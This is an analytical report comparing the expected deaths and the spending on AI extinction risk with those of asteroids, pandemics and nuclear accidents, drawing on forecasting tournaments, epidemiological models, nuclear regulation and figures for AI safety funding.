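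Kent's main objection is that a natural risk of extinction does not justify adding an avoidable one, even a smaller one. Everyone alive today will very probably die of natural causes within 120 years if nothing else kills them first, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more.

Kent also says the asteroid risk is avoidable. Scientists were already considering ways to prevent impacts when he wrote in 2003, and NASA has since moved an asteroid. Governments now spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on finding other asteroids, which suggests that society does not accept the risk as it stands.

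If the test's limit is the asteroid risk that remains after the surveys, it has become about a hundred times stricter because astronomers found that large asteroids will miss. A collider or an AI system could have passed the test in 1990 and failed it today without becoming any more dangerous. Using the long-run average risk would keep the limit fixed, but would compare AI with a danger that astronomers have largely ruled out for the next century.

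Kent concedes that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable, and does not claim to have refuted it. If someone could show that AI was less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction, that would be a good reason not to put AI ahead of asteroids in a budget for preventing extinction. But it would not settle whether the people building AI were entitled to impose the risk.

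## How does AI compare with pandemics and the money spent on them?

Pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory, so estimates of their toll can start from real deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the world had 14.8 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of Covid-19, than if earlier trends had continued. But three centuries of records contain only a handful of severe pandemics, so any yearly average depends on the assumptions researchers make to compensate for the limited data.

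### Two estimates of yearly deaths

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) estimates that influenza pandemics kill about 720,000 people a year on average. Its records go back to the 1700s and include six pandemics that each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent of the world's population, equivalent to between 2 and 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 influenza was far worse, killing at least 20 million of the 1.83 billion people then alive, or 1.1 per cent. The true toll was probably higher, because that total puts 14 million of the deaths in India, which had only 18 per cent of the world's people. One case is weak evidence of how often such a pandemic happens, so the paper takes the frequency from a model built for insurers, which gives a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance each year of an outbreak on the scale of 1918.

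They then fitted a curve, r(s), which gives the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than s people in every 10,000. The average toll is the area under this curve:

expected deaths per 10,000 people = ∫ r(s) ds.

Severe pandemics contribute 0.93 expected deaths a year for every 10,000 people, and moderate ones 0.05. The total of 0.98 comes to 720,000 deaths a year in the 2015 population of roughly 7.35 billion. A rough check gives a similar rate. A pandemic that kills 110 in every 10,000 people, with a yearly chance of 0.5 to 1 per cent, adds 0.55 to 1.1 expected deaths per 10,000 a year.

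A newer estimate, 2.5 million deaths a year, is more than three times as high. It comes from Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper for the Center for Global Development. They simulated outbreaks rather than taking averages directly from history, because a short record is likely to miss the worst events that could happen. For each outbreak, they drew values for features such as where it began, how easily it spread and how often it killed, using ranges based on past outbreaks. A computer model then simulated the disease's spread through the world's population, taking account of travel, vaccines and each country's ability to respond. In all, they simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year.

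Influenza causes 1.6 million of the 2.5 million deaths, new coronaviruses cause 890,000, and Ebola and similar fevers cause only 26,000. About half of the gap between the two totals comes from coronaviruses, which Fan and colleagues left out. The other half comes from influenza, because the simulations produce more than twice as many influenza deaths as the earlier curve.

Madhav and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It excludes laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, diseases unknown to science, and deaths after a new disease has settled into a regular pattern, as Covid has. They kept the figure in the later version for *Disease Control Priorities*, a World Bank series. But the figure could also be too high, because governments might respond to an extreme pandemic much more forcefully than the model assumes. Most of the team worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks,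 and outsiders cannot fully check the figure because part of the model's code is a commercial secret.

### Why a few huge outbreaks dominate the average

In nine out of ten simulated years, no new outbreak kills more than about 1,400 people.

| Chance in any year | An outbreak begins that kills at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 5.6 million |
| 2% | 35 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.1% | 220 million |

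Large outbreaks account for most of the average death toll because, over much of the range, the toll rises far faster than the probability falls. The yearly chance of more than 80,000 deaths is 6.8 per cent. The chance of more than 8 million, a hundred times as many, is 4.5 per cent, or about two-thirds as high, because a respiratory virus that spreads well enough to kill 80,000 people can usually spread around the world.

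Each year there is a 0.6 per cent chance of an outbreak that kills more than 100 million people. Such outbreaks therefore add at least 600,000 deaths to the yearly average, almost a quarter of the total, even though there is an 86 per cent chance that none will begin in the next 25 years. Only 1.4 per cent of the simulated outbreaks kill more than 50 million people, but they cause 68 per cent of the deaths. In *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers likewise attribute about 95 per cent of the expected cost of influenza pandemics to those that would kill more than 7 million people.

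Pandemics share a difficulty with extinction, because most of the expected deaths come from events that few living people have experienced. An average based on an ordinary decade would leave out nearly all of those deaths. But researchers can check a pandemic model's smaller outbreaks against real ones, and they have the 1918 flu as an example of a very large one.

### AI's toll beside the pandemic toll

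The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 implies 426,000 expected deaths a year from AI. This is about three-fifths of Fan and colleagues' figure for influenza and a sixth of the 2.5 million from the pandemic simulations. AI would match the simulated toll if the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 2.2 per cent, so any estimate below one per cent implies fewer expected deaths than the simulations do. The tournament's AI experts put the chance at 3 per cent, which implies about 3.4 million deaths a year, more than the simulated toll.

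The same tournament produced a much lower figure for pandemics. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 3.63 per cent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 4 per cent chance that a genetically engineered one would. The chance of a catastrophe, which kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 1 per cent for a natural pathogen and 0.8 per cent for an engineered one. If each event killed only the minimum needed to qualify, these forecasts would imply about 279,000 expected deaths a year.

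| Source of the pandemic toll | Deaths a year | AI has an equal toll if extinction by 2100 has a chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Madhav and colleagues, simulations | 2.5 million | 2.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, influenza only | 720,000 | 0.64% |
| Tournament superforecasters, minimum | 279,000 | 0.25% |

The simulations give a much higher chance of a severe natural pandemic than the superforecasters do. In the simulations, the yearly chance of a pandemic with more than 80 million deaths, about 1 per cent of humanity, is 0.8 per cent. If that chance stayed the same every year until 2100, the chance of at least one such pandemic by then would be about 45 per cent, twelve times the superforecasters' estimate of 3.63 per cent.

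The historical rate falls between the forecasts and the simulations. The teams in the tournament most often judged that pandemics killing more than 1 per cent of humanity had occurred at a rate of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, and several extended this to a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health. These justify some reduction, but a cut to about a sixth is large so soon after Covid. The simulations already include vaccination and other responses, so modern medicine cannot explain the whole difference between them and the forecasts.

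Whether AI or pandemics rank as the larger danger thus depends on both estimates. AI's expected toll is smaller if the superforecasters' estimate for AI is compared with the simulated pandemic toll, but larger if their estimates are used for both risks. Counting AI catastrophes that leave survivors widens the gap in the second comparison, because it raises AI's expected toll to at least 622,000 deaths a year. Using one group's estimates for both risks is at least consistent, though any general tendency to underrate disasters would lower both numbers.

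The expected death toll from AI is also based on a median estimate. The mean of the tournament participants' AI estimates implies about ten million deaths a year, four times the simulated toll from pandemics.

### Pathogens that could kill everyone

The comparison changes if only extinction counts, because almost all the expected deaths from pandemics come from events that humanity would survive. Williams gives median estimates for extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and from specialists in biological risk.

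| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The superforecasters' two pathogen estimates add up to about 0.012 per cent, or some 13,000 expected deaths a year. Their estimate for AI is 32 times as high. The specialists rate AI as only three times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent would put AI slightly below the superforecasters' total for pathogens, and Thorstad's one in five million would put it far below even natural pathogens.

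Counting future generations makes this difference far more important. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, the superforecasters' pathogen estimates imply an expected loss of about 12 billion of them, and their AI estimate of 0.38 per cent implies a loss of 380 billion. Both are much larger than the 185 million people whom pandemics would kill by 2100 at the simulated rate. On these estimates, someone who gives future lives full weight would worry more about AI than about pandemics, while someone who counts only deaths and trusts the simulations would worry more about pandemics.

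The pathogen estimates are even less reliable than the AI ones. The organisers feared that discussing how a disease might kill everyone would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction only in private surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Only seven biological specialists completed the second survey. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimates for both kinds of pathogen fell about tenfold.

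The disagreement over engineered pathogens is also hard to explain. The two groups gave similar forecasts for accidents, expecting 0.5 to 0.7 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, but their extinction estimates differ a hundredfold. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of the total risk with their estimates of how it might arise. The specialists may also have been thinking of routes the tournament had not asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1 per cent would also count as risk from AI.

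### What the world spends on preparation

Money for pandemics pays either for preparation, such as laboratories and training, or for response once people are falling ill. The Pandemic Fund, an international fund with the World Bank as trustee, mainly pays for preparation. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in its third round of grants (Pandemic Fund, 2026). The second round totaled $547 million, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, gives the total for all three rounds as $1.4 billion, across 67 projects in 128 countries.

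That is about $350 million a year since the fund's launch in 2022. Congress gave NASA's asteroid telescope a similar amount for 2026, although the simulated toll from pandemics is more than 27,000 times the toll from asteroids. But the grants are only a small part of the world's preparation. The fund says its grants have "mobilised" another $10.1 billion from governments and other donors, who might have spent some of it anyway. Rich countries also pay for their own laboratories, disease surveillance and medical stockpiles. In the United States, the Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs and equipment, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments.

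The grants pay for fairly ordinary things, such as training. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) lists more than 140,000 health workers trained to spot the early signs of an outbreak and more than 2,400 field epidemiologists trained to investigate one. The money is not purely for preparation, since $129 million of the second round went to ten countries already affected by mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox.

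Donors have offered less than the world is estimated to need. The Pandemic Fund wanted at least $2 billion for its second phase and had pledges of $982 million after an event in Brazil in 2024, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. Higgins's *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases* reports an older estimate, for vaccines alone, by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. CEPI calculated that developing at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost between $2.8 billion and $3.7 billion. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, the higher sum would be worth spending if it prevented about 260 expected deaths. Fan and colleagues put the expected yearly loss from influenza pandemics, including the value of the lives lost, at about $500 billion,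 or 0.6 per cent of the world's income.

Support weakened in 2025, when the United States dismantled much of its foreign aid system (Devex, *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*). In February 2026, the WHO warned that falling health budgets threatened recent gains in preparedness (fundsforNGOs, 2026). World leaders met at the United Nations in September and stressed the need for sustained investment (WHO, *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics*, 2026). A July draft of their declaration described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026). The General Assembly adopted the declaration with only three countries voting against it (Cullinan, 2026).

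*Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) describes several large pledges to global health made around the September meeting. Britain said at the meeting that it was putting £78 million into the response to Ebola in Africa and up to £100 million into CEPI's next programme of work.

### What Americans gave up for Covid

Responding to a pandemic can cost far more than preparing for one. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), through reduced economic activity, to address a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Four per cent of current American GDP is about $1.2 trillion, nearly 900 times what the Pandemic Fund has awarded in total.

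Jones, an economist at Stanford University, points out that many experts consider the risk from advanced AI to be at least 0.3 per cent. He uses the comparison with Covid to introduce a separate model of how much to spend on AI. If the Covid ratio is instead applied directly to the low extinction estimates, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify giving up about 5 per cent of one year's American GDP, or $21 billion a year if spread evenly until 2100. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent would justify up to $560 million a year.

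By the standards governments use for other risks, the Covid sacrifice was not obviously excessive. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, 4 per cent is $3,400 each. If a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes, the sacrifice was worthwhile if it lowered the average person's chance of dying by at least 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3 per cent. Across the country, that is roughly 110,000 deaths prevented. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that Americans would be willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming it would kill 0.44 per cent of them.

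Covid is a poor guide to what society would pay to reduce a risk like AI. The 0.3 per cent counts deaths despite the precautions, so the danger people were trying to avoid was larger. Much of the 4 per cent came from people staying at home to protect themselves and their families. They could see hospitals filling up, and they knew that avoiding crowds would help. People have no such evidence of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, and nobody can say with similar confidence which measures would reduce it. Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations, that the pandemic was fairly short, and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's more modest conclusion that large sums are easy to justify when they prevent many deaths.

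Pandemic preparation is a closer match, since it also means paying to reduce a danger that may never arrive. But the small sums spent on it are weak evidence that small sums are enough. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest soon after. Countries underfunded preparation for years before Covid, then accepted enormous losses within weeks of its arrival.

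Waiting until a danger is visible may do less harm with a pandemic than with AI. Most pandemics take months to spread, which gives people time to change their behaviour and develop vaccines. A slow AI disaster might allow a similar response, but if one moved too fast for people to react, only the precautions they had already taken could limit the harm.

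## How does AI compare with nuclear accidents and the money spent on preventing them?

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because regulators have put numbers on the accident risk they will tolerate and on the value of reducing it. However, a reactor accident could not kill everyone, and the worst one so far killed far fewer people than a moderate influenza pandemic.

### Counting the dead at Chernobyl and Fukushima

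In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026) counts 32 early deaths, three from the explosion and 29 from radiation sickness among patients Gale helped treat. Many children who drank contaminated milk later developed thyroid cancer, which is rarely fatal. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) gives about 6,000 cases and 15 deaths up to 2005.

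All the larger figures are projections, and they depend first on which people the researchers include. The table combines Gronlund's worldwide projection with three from *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006).

| Population | Projected cancer deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas | 4,000 | Not given |
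| Those people and other residents of contaminated areas, 6 million in all | 9,000 | Not given |
| 570 million people in 40 European countries | 16,000 | 6,700 to 38,000 |
| The world | 27,000 | 12,000 to 57,000 |

News reports most often put the number of deaths from Chernobyl at 4,000. Scientific American traces this figure to a 2005 United Nations press release, which presented it as new although it came from a 1996 paper. The figure leaves out nearly everyone who received a small dose of radiation.

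The main dispute is whether small doses kill anyone. The projections use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. Doses are measured in sieverts, and Gronlund's sources imply 0.057 cancer deaths per sievert of total dose across everyone exposed. Cardis and colleagues put the average European's dose from Chernobyl over 20 years at 0.0005 sieverts, about a fortieth of the natural background dose in that time. Across 570 million people, the total is 285,000 sieverts, and 285,000 × 0.057 is about 16,000 deaths. Each person's added chance of dying is only about 1 in 35,000.

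If doses that small are harmless, most of those deaths will never happen. The model is based largely on data from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, who received their doses all at once, whereas people near Chernobyl received theirs over decades. Apart from thyroid cancer, Cardis and colleagues found no rise in European cancer rates that they could clearly attribute to the accident. They would not expect to, because 16,000 deaths would be too few to detect among several hundred million other cancer cases. Gale accepts that most scientists use the model but calls the projections "fundamentally unverifiable". Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues put the toll above 230,000 in a 2009 book, but Gronlund discounts it because its sources are hard to assess and some of its data do not meet ordinary scientific standards.

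In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The evacuation probably killed more people than the radiation will. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University used the no-threshold model to project about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100, according to R&D World's *Researchers calculate global health impacts of the Fukushima nuclear disaster*. *Accounting for long-term doses* argues that this projection is too low because it leaves out the radioactive caesium that stays in the environment for years. The UN's scientific committee on radiation expects any future health effects to be too small to detect, according to the UN Information Service (2021).

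More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the move, some of hypothermia or kidney failure. Nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 died within about a year from the strain of their new living conditions. That number is also uncertain. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* explains that "disaster-related death" is a legal category in Japan, which local committees certify without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation.

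### From accident frequency to a yearly toll

Engineers estimate reactor risk by breaking an accident into steps. They estimate how often something goes wrong, such as a power cut, and multiply by the chance that each safety system then fails. The result is the core damage frequency, the yearly chance that the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Multiplying by the chance that radioactive material escapes from the building gives the frequency of a release, and multiplying again by the deaths from such a release gives expected deaths. The total risk is the sum over all the accidents the engineers can think of:

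expected deaths per year = Σ (frequency of accident × deaths it would cause).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses benchmarks for each reactor of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release. If the world's 400 or so reactors all just met the second benchmark, there would be a large early release every 250 years on average. If each release killed 27,000 people, Gronlund's estimate for Chernobyl, the expected toll would be about 110 deaths a year (27,000 ÷ 250).

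Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the first benchmark. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Thousands still at risk of death* quotes a broader count by Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, in which almost 1.5 per cent of reactors ever built have released modest to major amounts of radioactive material.

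The historical record also gives a yearly death toll directly. The table divides deaths at Chernobyl and Fukushima by the 70 years since 1956, when Britain opened Calder Hall, the first full-scale nuclear power station. Each row includes the deaths in the row above.

| Deaths counted | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths and thyroid cancer deaths at Chernobyl | 47 | 0.7 |
| Deaths among older Fukushima evacuees | About 1,550 | 22 |
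| Other projected cancers, central estimates | About 28,700 | 410 |
| Other projected cancers, top of the ranges | About 59,600 | 850 |

Nearly all the deaths in the last two rows come from one accident, which is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. One Chernobyl in 70 years would be unsurprising if the true average were anywhere between one every 13 years and one every 2,800 years. At 27,000 deaths per accident, that is about 10 to 2,100 deaths a year. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building to hold in a release, which suggests a future figure towards the lower end. But *Health effects of radiation and other health problems*, a 2015 review in *The Lancet*, notes that at least a third of the world's nuclear plants are in more densely populated areas than Fukushima's was.

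The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 implies 426,000 expected deaths a year from AI, about a thousand times the central figure of 410 for nuclear accidents. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent implies up to 27 times as many deaths as nuclear accidents, the superforecasters' one in a million by 2030 implies five times as many, and Thorstad's estimate implies about a tenth as many. Expected deaths from AI would equal those from nuclear accidents if the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 1 in 270,000. Counting only the 47 deaths that doctors can identify would lower that chance to about 1 in 170 million.

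### Safety goals and the price of a dose

The NRC adopted general safety goals in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. Under these goals, the chance that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should be at most a thousandth of that person's chance of dying in other accidents, and the chance that reactor operation gives a nearby resident a fatal cancer should be at most a thousandth of the chance from all other causes. The goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, and are not legally binding. The NRC's approach resembles the argument of dominant risk, which Kent rejected, in judging a man-made risk by how small it is compared with the risks people already face.

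Under their guidance, the NRC's staff value each rem of avoided radiation dose (0.01 sievert) at $5,200 in 2014 prices when deciding whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. At 0.057 deaths per sievert, this comes to about $9.1 million for each death prevented. That is close to the figure the US Department of Transportation used for road safety at the time, so it includes no special premium for nuclear deaths.

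By Gronlund's figures, Chernobyl exposed the world's population to a total of about 46.5 million rem, and avoiding that exposure would be worth about $240 billion. An improvement that lowered the annual chance of a similar release by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $2.4 million a year in health benefits.

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, installed instruments in their used-fuel pools and set up shared equipment depots. The industry estimates that it spent about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million for each of the country's 100 or so reactors. Even if the work removed a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of another Chernobyl at each reactor, it would take about 17 years for the value of the avoided radiation to match the cost.

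The NRC justified the main orders as necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and its rules do not allow cost to count against measures in that category. The upgrades also protect more than health. Fukushima's radiation may kill few people, but the accident emptied towns and ruined a power station. Dividing $4 billion by the lives saved therefore would not show how much American society is willing to pay to save a life. The same is true of the NRC's own budget, which has been a little under $1 billion a year and comes mostly from fees on the companies it regulates.

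### The American rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, with the aim of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the commission to reconsider both the no-threshold model and the rule that operators must keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. Under ALARA, operators must keep reducing doses as long as it is practical, even when they are already below the legal limit.

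In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which measures become stricter as a worker's dose nears the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the standards for exposure "are not changing". That is broadly true of the limits, but the proposal would let some workers exceed an annual limit if they stayed within a limit over several years, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA for the reactors it oversees. Officials expected to issue the NRC's final rules in November 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

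The NRC's proposal lists global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgent action.

Other changes concern how the commission licenses reactors.

- In March 2026 it finished a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, more than a year before the legal deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports.
- In October it allowed companies to support their applications with test results from reactors built under the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the president's order. Applicants must still show that any differences in design or site are safe.
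- In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### Kent's limit from the rules on nuclear waste

Kent used British nuclear waste rules to ask what risk of extinction a consistent government would accept. The National Radiological Protection Board, which then advised on radiation in Britain, wanted the risk of serious harm from a solid nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Unlikely natural events that could cause severe harm, such as an earthquake breaking open the store, had a separate limit of 1 in a million. These figures apply to the "critical group", typically between a few and a few hundred people,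 whose homes or habits expose them most.

Kent takes five deaths as typical of such an event and multiplies by the probability:

10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.

The equivalent chance of killing six billion people is

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Under the assumptions about risk aversion and mass deaths that Kent used in his collider calculation, any chance of extinction above this limit is at least as bad as a risk the rules already forbid. Every extinction estimate above zero in this comparison is far above the limit. Even Thorstad's estimate of one in five million by 2070 is about 4.5 million times the limit.

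The scaling has a weakness, however, because the British limit is the same whether the critical group has five members or 300. Kent's method gives a limit 60 times looser for 300 people than for five. The board seems to have limited the risk to each person, as the NRC's safety goals do. If it had wanted to limit total expected deaths, it would have set stricter limits for larger groups.

If the rule is read as a limit on each person's risk, it allows up to a 1 in a million chance of extinction a year, because each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals the chance that it happens. That is a billion times Kent's limit. The table spreads each AI estimate evenly over the years left in the period it covers.

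| Extinction estimate for AI | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in a million | Multiple of Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 19,000 | 51 | 51 billion |
| LeCun, below 0.01% (2100 assumed) | Up to 1 in 740,000 | Up to 1.4 | Up to 1.4 billion |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 4 million | 0.25 | 250 million |
| Thorstad, 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 220 million | 0.005 | 4.5 million |

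The looser limit is hard to accept on its own, because it would permit 8,300 expected deaths a year at today's population and would make a risk to all of humanity as tolerable as the same risk to five people. The board wrote its rule for sites that could harm only a few people, so the rule is not evidence that the board would have accepted the same risk to everyone. Kent is right that the number of people at risk should matter, but the waste rules do not show how much.

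Kent's limit looks far too strict when converted into money. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a government would pay no more than $71 a year to remove the entire risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Either the British rule is based on something other than the value of the lives at stake, or it requires more safety than those lives would justify. Kent accepts that a cost-benefit comparison might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict. He also considers the objection that people do not put survival above everything else, since many enjoy risky pleasures. He answers that risk policy counts lives because the value of life is more widely shared and more strongly held than most other values.

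### Do strict nuclear rules reflect dread?

Nuclear rules may be unusually strict because people fear radiation more than other dangers that kill as many. In surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in the 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The public's answers reflected how uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic an accident seemed, more than the number of deaths in an average year.

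If fear of this kind shaped the rules, they are a poor guide to what governments should spend on AI. Fear can also lead to harmful precautions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fukushima Death Toll Projections Based on Junk Science*, which criticizes the no-threshold model, argues that the evacuation caused the deaths at Fukushima. About 1,500 older evacuees died, compared with about 130 projected cancer deaths. These figures support that view, though the cancer toll would have been higher if everyone had stayed. Hospitals had no plan for such a large radioactive release, and better preparation could have saved many patients without leaving them in the fallout.

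Overly strict nuclear rules can also lead to deaths by keeping dirtier energy sources in use. Gale cites an estimate that coal mining alone kills 10,000 people a year, about 24 times the central figure for nuclear accidents. The comparison shows how many people a delay in replacing coal might kill, though it isn't a fair measure of safety per unit of electricity, because coal supplies more power.

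The case against ALARA is less clear. The NRC says the principle adds cost without a measurable safety benefit, but AIP reports that the agency's proposal would keep the no-threshold model. Under that model, every avoided dose prevents some expected deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points to the same tension. ALARA could still be too expensive for what it achieves, but the savings the commission could quantify come to only about $10.5 million a year for companies and regulators together, less than the value of one statistical life. If dropping ALARA gave 100,000 people an extra dose equal to about an eighth of natural background radiation, the expected deaths would cancel out the savings.

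The commission did not estimate the value of building new reactors faster, which might be far more than $10.5 million a year. A low death toll is also not enough to show that the rules are excessive, because strict rules may have prevented some accidents.

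## How much is spent on AI risk for each expected death?

Philanthropists, governments and companies have committed about $2 billion for 2026 to reducing severe risks from AI, with more than 90% of it coming from philanthropists. By contrast, public agencies pay for nearly all work on asteroids and much of the preparation for pandemics.

### Adding up the money

Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, publishes the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of philanthropic funders. The funding it lists adds up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

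More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, which funded the 2023 exercise with the sceptics under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mainly training and recruiting) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Commitments were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Some of this money will be spent over several years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, and the safety laboratory Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two. Outsiders cannot confirm the total from the funder's public list, which shows only $287 million of 2026 grants from the two relevant funds. Manifund points out that the list omits the largest AI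 safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

The next largest figures are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund estimates $250 million for the year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, stated a target of $200 million on a hiring page it has since removed. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million, but that total includes grants to causes such as animal welfare.

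Some of the money is also counted twice, because these organisations fund one another. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. If BlueDot, Manifund and a joint grant round called Lightcone Commons handled only money already counted elsewhere, the total would fall by $64 million, or about 3 per cent. If Longview's $200 million were removed as well, the total would fall by 14 per cent.

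Governments add much less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and researches ways to make them safer, has £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports a consistent figure: the government set aside £240 million for the institute in 2025, in a review covering three years of running costs and four of investment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which would add about $54 million a year if spread over three years.

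The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) gives its 2026 funding as $10 million, as in each of the two previous years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. Congressman Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more, since people who can test AI models earn far more in industry. Other countries also have AI safety institutes, so the British and American total of $100 million is a minimum for public spending.

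Company spending is the largest gap in the accounts. The leading AI developers employ safety researchers, but they do not appear to publish what this work costs. Manifund lists two company pledges to outside researchers. The chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and Mercor, which supplies AI training data, promised $5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered a new British laboratory up to £200 million of credits for using their models, but the laboratory will look for biological threats, so its work belongs under pandemic risk.

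| Source of money | Amount for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Target, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Upper limit, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Plan for the year |
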